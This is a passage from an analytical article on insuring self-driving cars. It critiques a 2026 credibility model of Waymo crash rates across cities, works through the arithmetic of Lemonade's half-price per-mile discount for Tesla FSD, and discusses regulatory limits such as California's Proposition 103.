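A more recent study did compare simulations with real crashes. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated ordinary traffic at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England, and used extreme value theory to predict crashes from the near misses. SUMO's rule-based drivers, with their default settings, gave predictions that were either zero or statistically invalid. The researchers also tested simulated drivers that had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. With these drivers, the average of five separate predictions fell within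 the 95% interval for the real crash rate at all five junctions. When the researchers combined the data from the five runs before making a prediction, the result fell within the interval at three of the five junctions.

This test was easy to pass because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years, which made the intervals very wide. A prediction of 4.25 crashes a year counted as a success at a junction that really had 2.67, but an insurer that overestimated claims by 60% would lose its customers. Counting the crashes inside the simulation was far less accurate, giving 47,304 a year at the same junction. The simulated drivers had learned from data with plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes, so they could imitate only the near misses.

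Robotaxi companies have much more detailed simulators, but a driving system may do better in simulated situations like those it trained on than on the road. Cruise, for example, turned its road data into millions of variations on real situations and used the results to train its driving software. An insurer should therefore ask for results from scenarios that the developer kept out of training. It could use them to compare software versions, but not to set the whole price. If a new version has 20% more near misses than the old one in the same scenarios, the insurer has a reason to question the assumed collision rate before the first claim arrives.

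## Setting a rate for a new city or new software: a 2026 credibility model

When a robotaxi company enters a new city, its insurer has to quote a price before the system has driven a mile there, and the software will probably be updated before the policy ends. The Cruise actuaries assumed a collision rate for a new market. Jang instead tries to estimate the rate from the system's crashes in other cities, giving the most weight to the cities most like the new one.

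Jang tests the method on 648 crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. That is 5.59 crashes per million miles, over an estimated 116 million rider-only miles. This rate includes crashes that other drivers caused, so it is about 13 times Waymo's rate of liability claims in the 2024 Swiss Re study.

The general approach makes sense, but the paper's forecasts for new cities are probably about six times too low.

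### Weighing a city's record against the average

Jang starts from a standard method called Bühlmann–Straub credibility, which dates from 1970. An actuary has two possible estimates of Phoenix's crash rate, which are Phoenix's own record and the average of all four cities. Phoenix's record contains random error, which shrinks as the miles accumulate. The average is wrong to the extent that Phoenix really differs from other cities. The method gives Phoenix's own record the weight

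Z = w ÷ (w + K)

and gives the average the remaining 1 − Z. Here w is the exposure, in millions of miles. K is the variance of the results within a city, per million miles, divided by the variance of the true rates between cities.

The formula minimizes the expected squared error of the combined estimate. If v is the variance within a city and a is the variance between cities, the error in the city's own record has a variance of v ÷ w, and the error in the average has a variance of about a. The best weight for the city's own record is then a ÷ (a + v ÷ w), which equals w ÷ (w + v ÷ a).

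In Jang's data K is about 56 million miles, so a city needs that many miles before its own record counts for half. Phoenix has 46.6 million miles and a weight of 0.455:

0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37 crashes per million miles

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight (Z) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
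| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

Austin has by far the highest crash rate, but the model gives its record so little weight that its estimate is almost the same as those for San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Actuaries like this method partly because it is easy to check. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) says the method has survived because an auditor can read the weight directly and because the formula doesn't depend on the exact statistical distribution of the losses. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) applies the method to group life insurance, where many employers also have too few claims to be priced on their own record.

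These rates need one correction before anyone charges them, because multiplying each estimate by the city's miles gives about 629 crashes in total, 3% fewer than the 648 that happened. The open textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) explains how to fix this by replacing the overall average with one that weights each city's rate by its Z. This changes the average from 5.59 to 5.87 and raises Phoenix's estimate to 4.52 and Austin's to 6.37, so the total matches the actual count.

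A weight of 0.455 is surprisingly low for a city with 134 crashes. If chance were the only source of error, Phoenix's true rate would very likely be between 2.4 and 3.4, well below the estimate of 4.37. When counts vary only by chance, their variance equals their average, so v would be 5.59. The variance between the four cities, after removing the part due to chance, is about 7.7. K would then be 5.59 ÷ 7.7, or about 0.7 million miles, which would give Phoenix a weight of 0.98 and Austin a weight of 0.91.

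Jang measures v from the data by comparing crash rates between quarters and software versions within each city, which gives a much larger K. Those rates seem to vary about 25 times as much as chance would explain. If the risk changes that much from quarter to quarter, Phoenix's past record is a poor guide to its future, and its low weight is right. But the comparison requires the miles driven by each version, which Waymo does not publish, so some of the variation may be error in the mileage.

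### Austin's missing miles

Errors in the mileage also distort the comparison between cities. Jang divided the 116 million miles among the cities by their share of all the miles Waymo had driven through December 2025. This assigns too many miles to Phoenix, where Waymo had driven a lot before the study began, and too few to Austin, where most of the driving is recent.

Waymo had driven 3.2 million miles in Austin by June 2025, according to the electric vehicle site EVMagz, and 15.8 million by March 2026, according to Waymo. That is 12.6 million miles in nine months, but Jang assigns Austin only 7.3 million for a slightly longer period. The table keeps Jang's total but splits it among cities according to each one's share of Waymo's miles in those nine months.

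| City | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's rate | Corrected miles (millions) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 36.2 | 7.02 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 33.2 | 4.03 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 34.4 | 5.41 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12.2 | 6.05 |

Austin's rate falls from the highest of the four to near the average. The highest rate is now 1.7 times the lowest, down from 3.5. Phoenix still looks safer than San Francisco, so the cities seem to differ, but by much less than the paper suggests.

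The mileage total is also too low, because Waymo drove 119 million miles in the four cities in those nine months alone. The crash count may be too high, because the miles are all rider-only but Jang describes no step for removing crashes that happened with a Waymo employee at the wheel. Both problems would make the crash rates look too high.

### Borrowing from similar cities

Bühlmann–Straub treats every other city as equally relevant. If the system has never driven in Boston, Boston's weight is zero and its estimate is simply the average. Jang's full model adds more detail by building each crash rate from several factors:

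crash rate = base rate × road and weather factors × city factor × version factor × factor for that version in that city

Suppose the base rate is 5 crashes per million miles, the city is 20% safer than expected from its roads and weather, the software version is 10% safer than average, and the combination of the two is 5% worse than expected. The estimated rate is then 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.05 = 3.78 crashes per million miles. The model assumes that each of these three factors is close to 1 unless the data show otherwise, so the estimate for a city or version with little crash data stays near the average.

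To decide how much one city's factor reveals about another's, Jang measures how alike they are:

1. Jang divides the four cities, plus Miami, Boston and Denver, into 5,239 hexagons about 460 meters across.
2. Public data describe each hexagon's roads, intersections, traffic signals, population, commuting, land use and past crashes.
3. A small neural network converts each description into 32 numbers. Jang trains it to give similar numbers to hexagons where human drivers have similar crash rates.
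4. Averaging the hexagons gives 32 numbers for each city, and the distance d between two cities' numbers determines their similarity:

S = e^(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

Identical cities score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. Jang sets ℓ so that the median pair scores 0.5. Austin and Phoenix score 0.91, Boston and San Francisco 0.87, and Miami and San Francisco 0.80. Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix. Los Angeles is between the two groups.

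If San Francisco were the only city with a record, the model would give Boston 87% of San Francisco's city effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. A San Francisco factor of 1.20 would become 1.20^0.87, or 1.17, for Boston. The uncertainty about Boston's factor would be about half (√(1 − 0.87²)) of what it would be without San Francisco's record. When several cities have records, the model also accounts for how similar they are to each other, so Phoenix and Austin do not count as two independent pieces of evidence about Denver.

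A regulator could ask which cities a proposed rate comes from and get a numerical answer, which Jang considers an advantage over an actuary's unexplained judgment. That is a real benefit if the similarities reflect what makes driving hard for the software. There are several reasons to doubt that they do:

- The human crash rates used in training come from NHTSA's database of fatal crashes, while most insurance claims come from minor ones.
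- Each hexagon counts according to its area, even if robotaxis rarely go there. Waymo publishes its miles for map cells of about half a square mile, so an insurer could weight by actual driving instead.
- The weather data cover rain and fog but not snow. Waymo notes that none of its current cities gets much snow, so its record contains almost no information about a Boston or Denver winter.
- Austin and Phoenix are the most similar pair with a driving record, yet they have the highest and lowest crash rates in Jang's data. Correcting the miles reduces the gap, but Austin's rate is still 50% higher.

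### Forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver

Jang forecasts the crash rate in three cities as if Waymo had never driven there, then updates each forecast to reflect a first million miles with zero, one or three crashes. All figures in the table are crashes per million miles.

| City | Most similar known city | Median forecast | 95% interval | After 0 crashes | After 1 crash | After 3 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
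| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 2.19 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.76 |

The update begins with thousands of possible crash rates drawn from the forecast. Each rate gets a weight equal to the chance that it would produce the observed number of crashes. If there are three crashes in the first million miles, a rate of 3 per million miles had a 22% chance of producing them and a rate of 1 had a 6% chance, so the higher rate gets almost four times the weight. Miami's estimate moves the most because its forecast was the least certain.

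This is a sensible way to revise a price, because it uses the first million miles without relying on them too much.

The forecasts are harder to defend. The top of Miami's interval is about 250 times the bottom, which is too wide a range to set a price from. Jang says an interval's width depends on how similar the city is to known ones and how much is known about those. But Denver has the narrowest interval, even though its closest match is the weakest of the three.

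Jang's estimates of the four known city factors are also all close to 1, ranging from 0.98 to 1.10, so inheriting 87% of San Francisco's factor shifts Boston's forecast by only about 2%. The differences between the forecasts must come mainly from the road and weather factors. The model estimates six of these from only four cities, and none of the six estimates is clearly different from zero.

### A missing factor of six

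A more basic problem is that the median forecasts run from 0.68 to 1.18 crashes per million miles, while the lowest rate in any observed city is 2.90. Nothing about Miami, Boston or Denver explains why the same cars would crash so much less there. San Francisco, Boston's closest match, has six times Boston's forecast rate.

The paper's formula for a new city probably explains this, because it multiplies the base rate by the road, weather and city factors but leaves out the version factor. Jang estimates the base rate at e^0.02, or 1.02 crashes per million miles. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, the version factor is e^1.81, or 6.1. Their product is 6.2, close to the observed average of 5.59. Without the version factor, the forecast for a typical city is about 1.

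| City | Published median | With the version factor restored |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | About 4.2 |
| Boston | 1.18 | About 7.2 |
| Denver | 0.98 | About 6.0 |

The corrected medians are all within the range of the observed cities. They are approximate, because restoring the factor properly would require rerunning the model with the factor included in every simulated rate.

Rerunning the model would probably also narrow the intervals. The data clearly show that the base rate multiplied by the main version's factor is about 6, but not how to divide it between the two. If the base rate is higher than estimated, the version factor must be lower. Using the base rate alone keeps its uncertainty but drops the factor that would offset it. That uncertainty alone covers a 19-fold range, about the same as Denver's entire interval.

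Waymo would be more likely to launch in a new city with software close to what it already uses than with entirely new software. Entirely new software could justify the omission, since its factor would be unknown and 1 would be the best estimate. But the forecast should then include the chance that the new version is much better or worse than average, and the formula does not.

Waymo's launch in Atlanta offers a rough check. Over its first 8.6 million rider-only miles there, Waymo had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 across all its cities. Atlanta's rate for injury crashes alone is higher than Jang's median forecast for all reported crashes in Miami, even though injury crashes are only about one in eight of those reported in the four study cities. The Atlanta rate is imprecise because it is based on about seven crashes, but it suggests that a new city's crash rate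 is similar to that of the others, rather than a sixth of it.

An insurer that used the published forecasts would charge far too little and then misread the early results. It would conclude that something had gone wrong in a city with three crashes in its first million miles, which Jang treats as a bad start, even though that is better than the average of the four known cities. At their average rate, a new city would be expected to have between five and six crashes over that distance, and would have three or fewer only about one time in five.

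### Version factors without version miles

A factor of 6.1 for the main version is hard to believe. The crash reports list three versions, and Jang's estimates imply that the main one crashes about 14 times as often per mile as one of the others and 16 times as often as the third. The two rarer versions together account for only about six crashes.

To calculate a crash rate for each software version, Jang needed to know how far each one had driven. The downloads that Waymo (2025) describes list miles by city and map cell but have no field for software version. Jang explains how the miles were divided between cities, but not how they were divided between versions.

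Suppose self-driving cars in a city crash 56 times over 10 million miles in one quarter. 55 of the crashes involve cars running the main software version, and one involves a new version that ran on a few cars.

| How the miles are divided | Main version's rate | New version's rate |
|---|---|---|
| As driven: 9.8 million and 0.2 million | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Equally: 5 million each | 11.0 | 0.2 |

The two versions are about equally safe, but dividing the miles equally makes the main one look 55 times as dangerous. Jang may have divided the miles differently, but any method that gives the rare versions too many miles would produce the paper's pattern of a large factor for the main version and small ones for the rest. Such a method would also add false variation within each city, which would help explain why K is so large.

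Jang acknowledges that public data contain too little detail about software versions to show how a version's performance differs between cities, but considers the overall version effect better established. That confidence seems misplaced. The comparison rests on six crashes and an unknown number of miles, so an insurer should not use these version factors.

The labels are also too broad. Each combines a hardware generation with a software version number, and nearly all the crashes over almost a year have the same label, "5th Generation ADS Version 10". If Waymo updates its software anywhere near as often as Cruise did, that label covers many releases.

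### Does the similarity measure improve the forecasts?

Jang tests five models by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. A model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual number of crashes, added up over the four cities. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Total score |
|---|---|
| One average rate for every city | −133.2 |
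| City factors, with no similarity between cities | −28.2 |
| Similarity based on human crash rates only | −29.6 |
| Learned similarity | −30.2 |
| Similarity based on raw road and weather data | −30.2 |

The single average does badly mainly because of Phoenix. The other three cities' combined rate predicts about 345 crashes there, but Phoenix had 134. The models with city factors do better because they allow a new city to differ from the average, so they give a wider range of predictions. A single rate for every city is complete pooling, though Jang calls this result a win over "no pooling". With no pooling, each city would have its own rate, and there would be no way to predict the rate in a new city.

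The mileage error accounts for part of the single average's poor score. With the corrected miles, the single average would predict about 206 crashes in Phoenix, and its total score would improve from −133 to roughly −43. Allowing for differences between cities would probably still help, but by much less than in the table.

The learned similarity did slightly worse than having no similarity measure, though the order of the last four models changes when Jang reruns the simulation. To find out whether four cities were too few, Jang created artificial data in which the learned similarity was correct by design. Even then, about a quarter of the four-city tests showed no benefit from it. More miles in the same four cities would not solve this, because the test would still have only four city effects. Jang estimates that a test would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an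 advantage over the measure based on raw road and weather data.

That result explains why the test was inconclusive, but it isn't evidence that the similarity measure works, because the simulation assumed it does. Until there is a better test, an insurer has no good reason to prefer a neural network to a simpler model that is easier to explain to a regulator.

Twelve cities may soon be available for the test. NHTSA's file already contained Waymo crashes in thirteen: the four in the study, plus Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, Washington, Orlando, San Antonio, Nashville and Philadelphia. Jang left out those nine mostly because they lacked steady data and reliable mileage. Waymo's safety page gives miles for only five areas, so the test depends as much on more mileage data as on new launches.

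### What an insurer would need from the operator

With the right data, Jang's model could produce a useful version factor. Suppose the crash rates of an operator's past releases typically differed from their average by about 15%. Before a new release had driven any miles, the insurer would expect it to have the average crash rate, with a 95% range from roughly 25% lower to 34% higher. The insurer could base the premium on the average and add a margin for that uncertainty.

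The release's own record would then gain weight. In a simplified version of Jang's model, a record of N crashes has a weight of N ÷ (N + 1/τ²), where τ is the typical difference between releases. If τ is 0.15, the record needs about 44 events to reach a weight of one half. How long that takes depends on which events the insurer counts.

| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed for half weight | Time for Waymo's fleet |
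|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 5.59 | 8 million | About two weeks |
| Liability claim | 0.43 | 103 million | About six months |

The times in the table assume that the whole fleet runs the release and drives 51 million miles a quarter, Waymo's mileage in spring 2026. Claims would also take longer to arrive than the table allows, and the operator might have replaced the release several times by then. Crash reports are therefore the only practical way to adjust the price for a new release while it is still on the road.

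Jang's model also ignores the order of the versions, so it treats a new release as equally similar to last month's release and to one from two years ago. Most updates presumably change only part of the software, so an insurer would do better to start from the previous release's factor and allow a larger change after a major rewrite or a new set of sensors.

To do this, the insurer needs monthly data from the operator on miles, crashes and claims for each combination of area and software version, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. It also needs to know when each release reached each city and what hardware it ran on. Waymo must already have nearly all of this data, since it knows where its cars drive and what software they run.

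The claims data should include amounts as well as counts. Jang leaves severity to future work, but a version factor based only on claim frequency could badly mislead an insurer. If 90% of a fleet's claims are for minor damage averaging $5,000 and 10% are for injuries averaging $100,000, the average claim is $14,500. A software release that prevented half of the minor claims and none of the injuries would cut the number of claims by 45%, but their total cost by only about 16%.

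## Charging by who is driving: Lemonade and Tesla Insurance

An insurer that wants a driving system's miles and claims by software version usually has to ask the operator. Lemonade, an American online insurer, now collects some of this data from its customers' own Teslas. In January 2026 it launched a policy that charges about half as much per mile while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is steering, so the price per mile can change several times during one trip. FSD is driver assistance, so the owner must keep watching the road and stays responsible for the car even while the software is on.

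Tesla also sells insurance and has far more data about FSD than Lemonade does, but it takes at most 10% off the premium for using FSD. The public evidence doesn't show which company's discount better matches FSD's effect on crash risk.

### How the policy works

Lemonade charges a low base rate, which applies even when the car is parked, plus a few cents per mile. With the customer's permission, it reads the car's data through Tesla's Fleet API, which gives other companies access to vehicle data, so the owner doesn't have to install a device or report mileage. Shai Wininger, Lemonade's president and co-founder, said the cars send signals every second, according to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* (2026).

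These data show which miles the car drove with FSD on. Lemonade's pricing models also use the installed FSD version and the precision of the car's sensors, as Claims Journal reported at the launch. Customers can earn further discounts for driving safely themselves. The cover and the claims process are the same whether FSD is on or off, so FSD affects only the price.

The policy started in Arizona on January 26 and in Oregon a month later. It reached Indiana on June 3, according to CollisionWeek's *Lemonade Expands Autonomous Car Insurance for Tesla FSD to Indiana* (2026), and Colorado later that month. Basenor's *Lemonade's 50% FSD Insurance Discount Reaches Tennessee* dates the Tennessee launch to August 3, and Missouri followed on September 2. In November, Lemonade still listed six states for this policy, compared with 14 for its car insurance overall.

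At first the policy accepted only Teslas with the company's newer computer, Hardware 4, and recent firmware. In October Lemonade (2026) added older Hardware 3 cars that run a version called FSD v14 Lite. These cars get a 30% discount in Arizona, Colorado and Tennessee, according to Kavout's *Is Lemonade's Autonomous Car Insurance a Game Changer for LMND*. The advertised discount for Hardware 4 cars was 50% in both January and September. This difference is the clearest public sign that Lemonade sets different prices for different versions of the driving system.

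### Half-price miles, but not a half-price bill

Suppose a customer pays a base charge of $40 a month plus 6 cents a mile, and drives 1,000 miles in a month. Without FSD, the bill is $100. With FSD on for 600 of those miles, it is $82.

| Part of the bill | Miles | Rate | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base charge | | | $40 |
| Manual miles | 400 | 6¢ | $24 |
| FSD miles | 600 | 3¢ | $18 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $82 |

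The saving is 18%, because the discount applies to only some of the miles and the miles make up only some of the bill:

saving = 50% × share of miles with FSD on × share of the bill that depends on miles = 50% × 60% × 60% = 18%

Even a customer who used FSD for every mile would save only 30%. With the 30% discount for Hardware 3 cars, the same 600 miles would save about 11%.

Charging a base rate makes sense because FSD does not prevent theft or hail damage. It also means the discount is unlikely to persuade many people to start using FSD. Stumpf reports in *Tesla FSD Super Users Can Now Get Half-Price Car Insurance* that drivers who did not already own the software had to pay $99 a month to subscribe. At a saving of 3 cents a mile, they would need to drive 3,300 miles a month with FSD to recover that.

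### Why Tesla offers only 10%

Tesla Insurance bases its premiums on how the customer drives. Its Safety Score reflects hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely and driving late at night, and the premium can change each month with the average score over the past 30 days. The FSD discount is separate. Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount* compares the two companies' offers as of January 2026.

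| | Lemonade | Tesla Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest FSD discount | About 50% of the per-mile rate | 10% of the premium for certain coverages |
| FSD use needed | Any | At least 1% of miles, and 50% for the full discount |
| States | Arizona, then Oregon | Arizona and Texas |

Lemonade's discount is five times as large as Tesla's in percentage terms, as Electrek reports, but the two percentages apply to different amounts. In the example above, a customer who used FSD for half of the miles would save $15 with Lemonade. Tesla's full discount on a $100 premium would be $10 if every coverage qualified, which is 2 cents for each of the 500 FSD miles, or a third off the 6-cent rate. Using FSD for more than half of the miles would increase the Lemonade discount but not the Tesla one.

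Electrek also asks why Tesla, which has claimed that FSD is nine to ten times safer than human drivers, doesn't charge its own customers accordingly. One reason may be that its ordinary rates already include some of the benefit. Suppose Tesla's customers use FSD for 30% of their miles, those miles cost half as much to insure, and all claims depend on miles driven. The average customer would then cost 15% less to insure than one who never uses FSD, and a rate based on the whole group's claims would already be 15% lower.

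But this can't fully explain the low cap. A customer who used FSD for 60% of miles would cost 30% less to insure than one who never used it, and about 18% less than the average customer. Either Tesla is keeping some of the saving, or its insurance claims show a smaller benefit than it advertises.

Tesla weights its Safety Score by the miles driven with FSD off, so someone who uses FSD for 900 of 1,000 miles gets a score based on the other 100. A few hard stops then count for much more than they would for someone who drove all 1,000 miles themselves.

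### Where the 50% comes from

Lemonade argues that software with cameras on every side, fast reactions and no fatigue is a different kind of driver, and that insurers should charge for it separately once they can tell when it is on. Other insurers mostly charge the same for every mile a Tesla drives, according to *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026). If FSD miles are safer, a flat price overcharges the people who use FSD most, and Lemonade can win them as customers. The principle is sound, but FSD miles may not cost half as much to insure.

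Lemonade has explained its 50% discount in different ways. One of its pages cites Tesla figures of 52% fewer crashes overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere. Another, *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe*, cites seven times fewer major and minor collisions. That would be a fall of 86%, yet the discount on that page is also 50%. *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile* (Phillips, 2026) reports that managers told investors that the 50% came from Lemonade's own analysis and that public figures suggest savings at least as large.

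Lemonade can't have had many claims of its own from FSD miles when it set the price. It announced its connection to Tesla cars on December 11, 2025, less than six weeks before launching the policy. The discount must therefore have relied mainly on Tesla's data, and Wininger gave no details about those data. Outside experts have called Tesla's public safety report potentially misleading, and NHTSA has investigated crashes and traffic violations involving FSD.

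Even with a correct crash figure, an insurer would need to know how much the crashes cost to set a price, especially for Teslas, which are expensive to repair. Insuring a Tesla costs about $4,149 a year, compared with a national average of $2,513, and Recamara attributes the gap mainly to repair costs.

### A record that belongs to two drivers

FSD's crash record depends partly on the people supervising it. Wininger told reporters that the 50% discount reflects the improvement in "you as a driver using this technology", not the technology driving by itself. The discount is therefore a poor guide to the cost of insuring a car that nobody supervises, such as Tesla's Cybercab.

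In Swiss Re's first study, Waymo's system had far fewer property damage claims per mile with trained staff watching than without them. Tesla's system is supervised by its customers, who have no such training and vary widely in how closely they watch.

This makes it hard to know whether everyone should get the same discount. Suppose a careful driver pays 4 cents for a manual mile and a risky one pays 10. At half price, they pay 2 and 5 cents for a mile with FSD on. That is right if the crash rate with FSD on still depends heavily on the person. If it depends almost entirely on the software, both drivers' FSD miles might cost Lemonade 3 cents to insure, so it would undercharge the careful driver and overcharge the risky one. Lemonade could eventually use its claims to find out which is true. If young drivers have about the same claim rate as older ones with FSD on, the person matters little.

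The human supervisor may also get worse at catching mistakes as the software improves. Frank Douma, a transport researcher who spoke to actuaries at the seminar that Insurance Journal covered, asked how to keep a person "sharp enough to take over the car". A driver who has to step in every thousand miles is probably less alert than one who steps in every ten, so a version that makes fewer mistakes could still have more crashes per mistake. An insurer therefore can't assume that the supervisor will do as well with the next version as with the last.

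### Highway miles and city miles

A comparison of crash rates can make FSD look safer just because people use it on safer roads. Suppose a city mile is three times as risky as a highway mile, and the software has no effect at all on safety. If 80% of FSD miles are on highways, compared with 40% of manual miles, the relative crash rates are:

FSD: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Manual: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2

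The FSD rate is 36% lower (1.4 ÷ 2.2 = 0.64). With the same mix of roads, an observed 50% reduction would mean the software had reduced crashes by only about 21%.

Tesla's separate figures for highways and other roads reduce this problem. Both show a reduction, so the road mix can't fully explain the 52%. But "other roads" includes both wide suburban avenues and crowded downtown streets, and drivers may prefer to use FSD on the easier ones.

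The difference between 14% and 63% also affects the price. Suppose claims cost 2.7 cents per manual mile on the highway and 8.2 cents in the city, for an average of 6 cents if a driver does 40% of their miles on the highway. Applying Tesla's reductions to these costs gives the claims cost of an FSD mile.

| Road | Manual mile | FSD mile |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |
| City | 8.2¢ | 3.0¢ |

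A flat price of 3 cents a mile would cover the claims from FSD miles on both kinds of road, but the insurer would lose money on the manual miles. A driver who uses FSD for 400 highway miles and drives 600 city miles by hand costs about $58 in claims but pays $48 in mileage charges. Before the driver used FSD, the claims and the charges were both $60. FSD prevented about $1.50 of claims but lowered the bill by $12.

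A driver who does the reverse, using FSD in the city and driving by hand on the highway, costs the insurer about $29 and pays $42. An insurer could fix both errors by varying its rates by type of road as well as by mode. Lemonade's models may already allow for some of this, since they use factors besides the mode.

### Who uses FSD, and when

Drivers can also make FSD look safer by switching it off when conditions get difficult. FSD relies mainly on cameras, which critics say makes it vulnerable in bad weather. Suppose 5% of all miles are in heavy rain, where the crash risk is four times as high, and drivers use FSD for half of their other miles but never in heavy rain. FSD's crash rate would then be 22% below the manual rate even if it had no effect on safety.

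FSD users may also differ from other drivers. They have a recent car and have paid for the software, and a comparison with all American drivers would count any benefit from either as a benefit of FSD. HLDI's Mazda study had the same problem with buyers of optional features.

The fairest test would compare the same person, in the same car, on the same kind of road at the same time of day, with FSD on and off. Lemonade's second-by-second data are well suited to this. The test would require a lot of driving, because most people have no crash in a year, but the insurer could start by comparing hard stops and other near misses.

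Selection also occurs when people choose an insurer. Lemonade said that new customers were about 70% more likely to buy this policy than a comparable one without the FSD discount. That is good for sales, but it could also mean the policy is underpriced, since a discount attracts buyers whether or not it matches the risk. Heavy FSD users gain most by switching to Lemonade, so if the discount is too large, adverse selection will add to the losses.

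### The seconds before a crash

A driver supervising FSD is supposed to take over when it makes a mistake. If the car crashes two seconds after the driver takes over, the driver was in control at the moment of impact, but the software may have caused the danger.

A simple count of crashes by mode can therefore be badly misleading. If Teslas drove 10 million miles in each mode and had 20 crashes with FSD on and 40 with it off, FSD would appear to cut crashes by 50%. But if drivers had taken over from FSD just before 10 of the 40 manual crashes, counting those 10 as FSD crashes would give 30 in each mode, and no reduction.

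Counting every crash that happens after FSD is switched off against the software would also be unfair, since a driver might switch it off to park and then scrape a post. Analysts usually set a time limit, such as the five seconds in Swiss Re's first study or the 30 seconds in NHTSA's reporting order. A longer limit means more crashes count against the software.

An insurer should ask the carmaker which limit it used and recalculate the crash rate with several others. If the reduction in the crash rate is 50% at zero seconds and 45% at ten, takeovers hardly affect the result. If the reduction at ten seconds is only 10%, the insurer needs to read the individual crash records before it offers a discount.

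Whether the few seconds around a takeover count as FSD or human driving changes a Lemonade customer's bill by at most a fraction of a cent, because the car covers very little distance in that time. The choice matters for next year's rate, when the company has to decide which claims to attribute to FSD.

### What the claims show so far

Lemonade's headline results don't separate FSD miles from the rest of its car insurance. Its loss ratio for cars, the share of premiums that goes to claims, was 82% in the second quarter of 2025 and 76% in the third, both before the FSD policy existed. For the second quarter of 2026, Lemonade (2026) reported a loss ratio of 60% for the whole company, including home and pet insurance.

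Even an up-to-date figure for all cars would be of little use for judging FSD. If FSD policies brought in 5% of car premiums and had a very high loss ratio of 120%, while the rest had a ratio of 75%, the overall loss ratio would be about 77%.

Lemonade will need time to find out whether a 50% discount is justified. Suppose it has 1,000 customers who each drive 600 FSD miles a month, or 7.2 million miles a year in total. At Swiss Re's benchmark of 3.1 property damage claims per million miles, human drivers would have about 22 claims over that distance. If Lemonade's customers had 11, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 12% to 75%. With 10,000 customers and ten times as many claims, it would run from about 40% to 59%, which is narrow enough to confirm or reject a 50% discount. By the time Lemonade had that much data, Tesla would probably have replaced the software. Davis makes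 the same point about last quarter's version in *Your Tesla is a safer driver than you are says insurer*, and also raises the risk of rare, severe losses and of one fault affecting many cars.

The company spends about 5% of premiums on handling claims, compared with an industry average of around 9%, which gives it a modest margin for error in its pricing. But if the true reduction were 30% instead of 50%, the 600 FSD miles in the earlier example should cost 4.2 cents each, and the $82 bill would be $7.20 too low. That shortfall is about 9% of the premium, more than twice the company's advantage in claims handling.

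Wininger promised that prices would fall as FSD gets safer. He did not promise to raise them if an update makes FSD less safe, though an insurer that prices by version must be ready to raise prices as well as lower them.

### Depending on the carmaker's data

Tesla provides the safety statistics behind the discount, as well as records of who was driving and which software version the car was running. It also makes the car and competes with Lemonade for the same customers. Wininger said neither company pays the other under their agreement, so Lemonade has no direct financial reason to overstate FSD's safety. But Tesla benefits when an outside insurer advertises Tesla's software as twice as safe, and it could make its data harder to get if the insurer's own results turned out badly.

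Carmakers have reasons to withhold such data from insurers, one of which Holden Benon, an insurance lawyer, explained in PropertyCasualty360 in 2022. A record showing that the software was driving could help an injured person sue the manufacturer, or help the insurer recover from the manufacturer what it had paid on a customer's claim. The second-by-second record that lets Lemonade charge half price could thus become evidence against Tesla. Benon suggests that governments standardize what each side must share.

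An insurer in Lemonade's position should at least secure the right to keep the data for every crash it pays for, including the driving mode and software version in use during the last minute before impact. It should also get notice of each new software version, and data on the miles driven in each mode and on each type of road by all Teslas in the states where it operates, not just those it insures. Without the wider mileage data, it can't check whether its customers are typical.

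### Proposition 103 and state approval

In the United States, an insurer generally has to file its rates with each state, and some states require approval before the insurer can use them. In September 2026, New York rejected a filing from Tesla's insurance company because it would have covered only Teslas, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026).

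California has particularly strict rules. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get approval before they change their rates. It also requires them to base car premiums on three factors, in decreasing order of importance:

1. the driver's safety record
2. the number of miles driven each year
3. the driver's years of experience.

Insurers can use other factors only if the state's insurance commissioner has adopted them by regulation, and these must count for less than the first three. Good drivers are entitled to a discount of at least 20%.

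A software factor is not on the list, so it would rank fourth at best. Suppose, to simplify, that inexperience can raise a premium by up to 40%, and that no lower-ranked factor may have a larger effect. The largest possible discount for software would then be about 29% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4), even if claims justified a 50% discount. If the rule instead compares the average effect across all of an insurer's customers, a big discount for a few Tesla owners might be allowed, and the limit would matter only once a large share of customers used the software.

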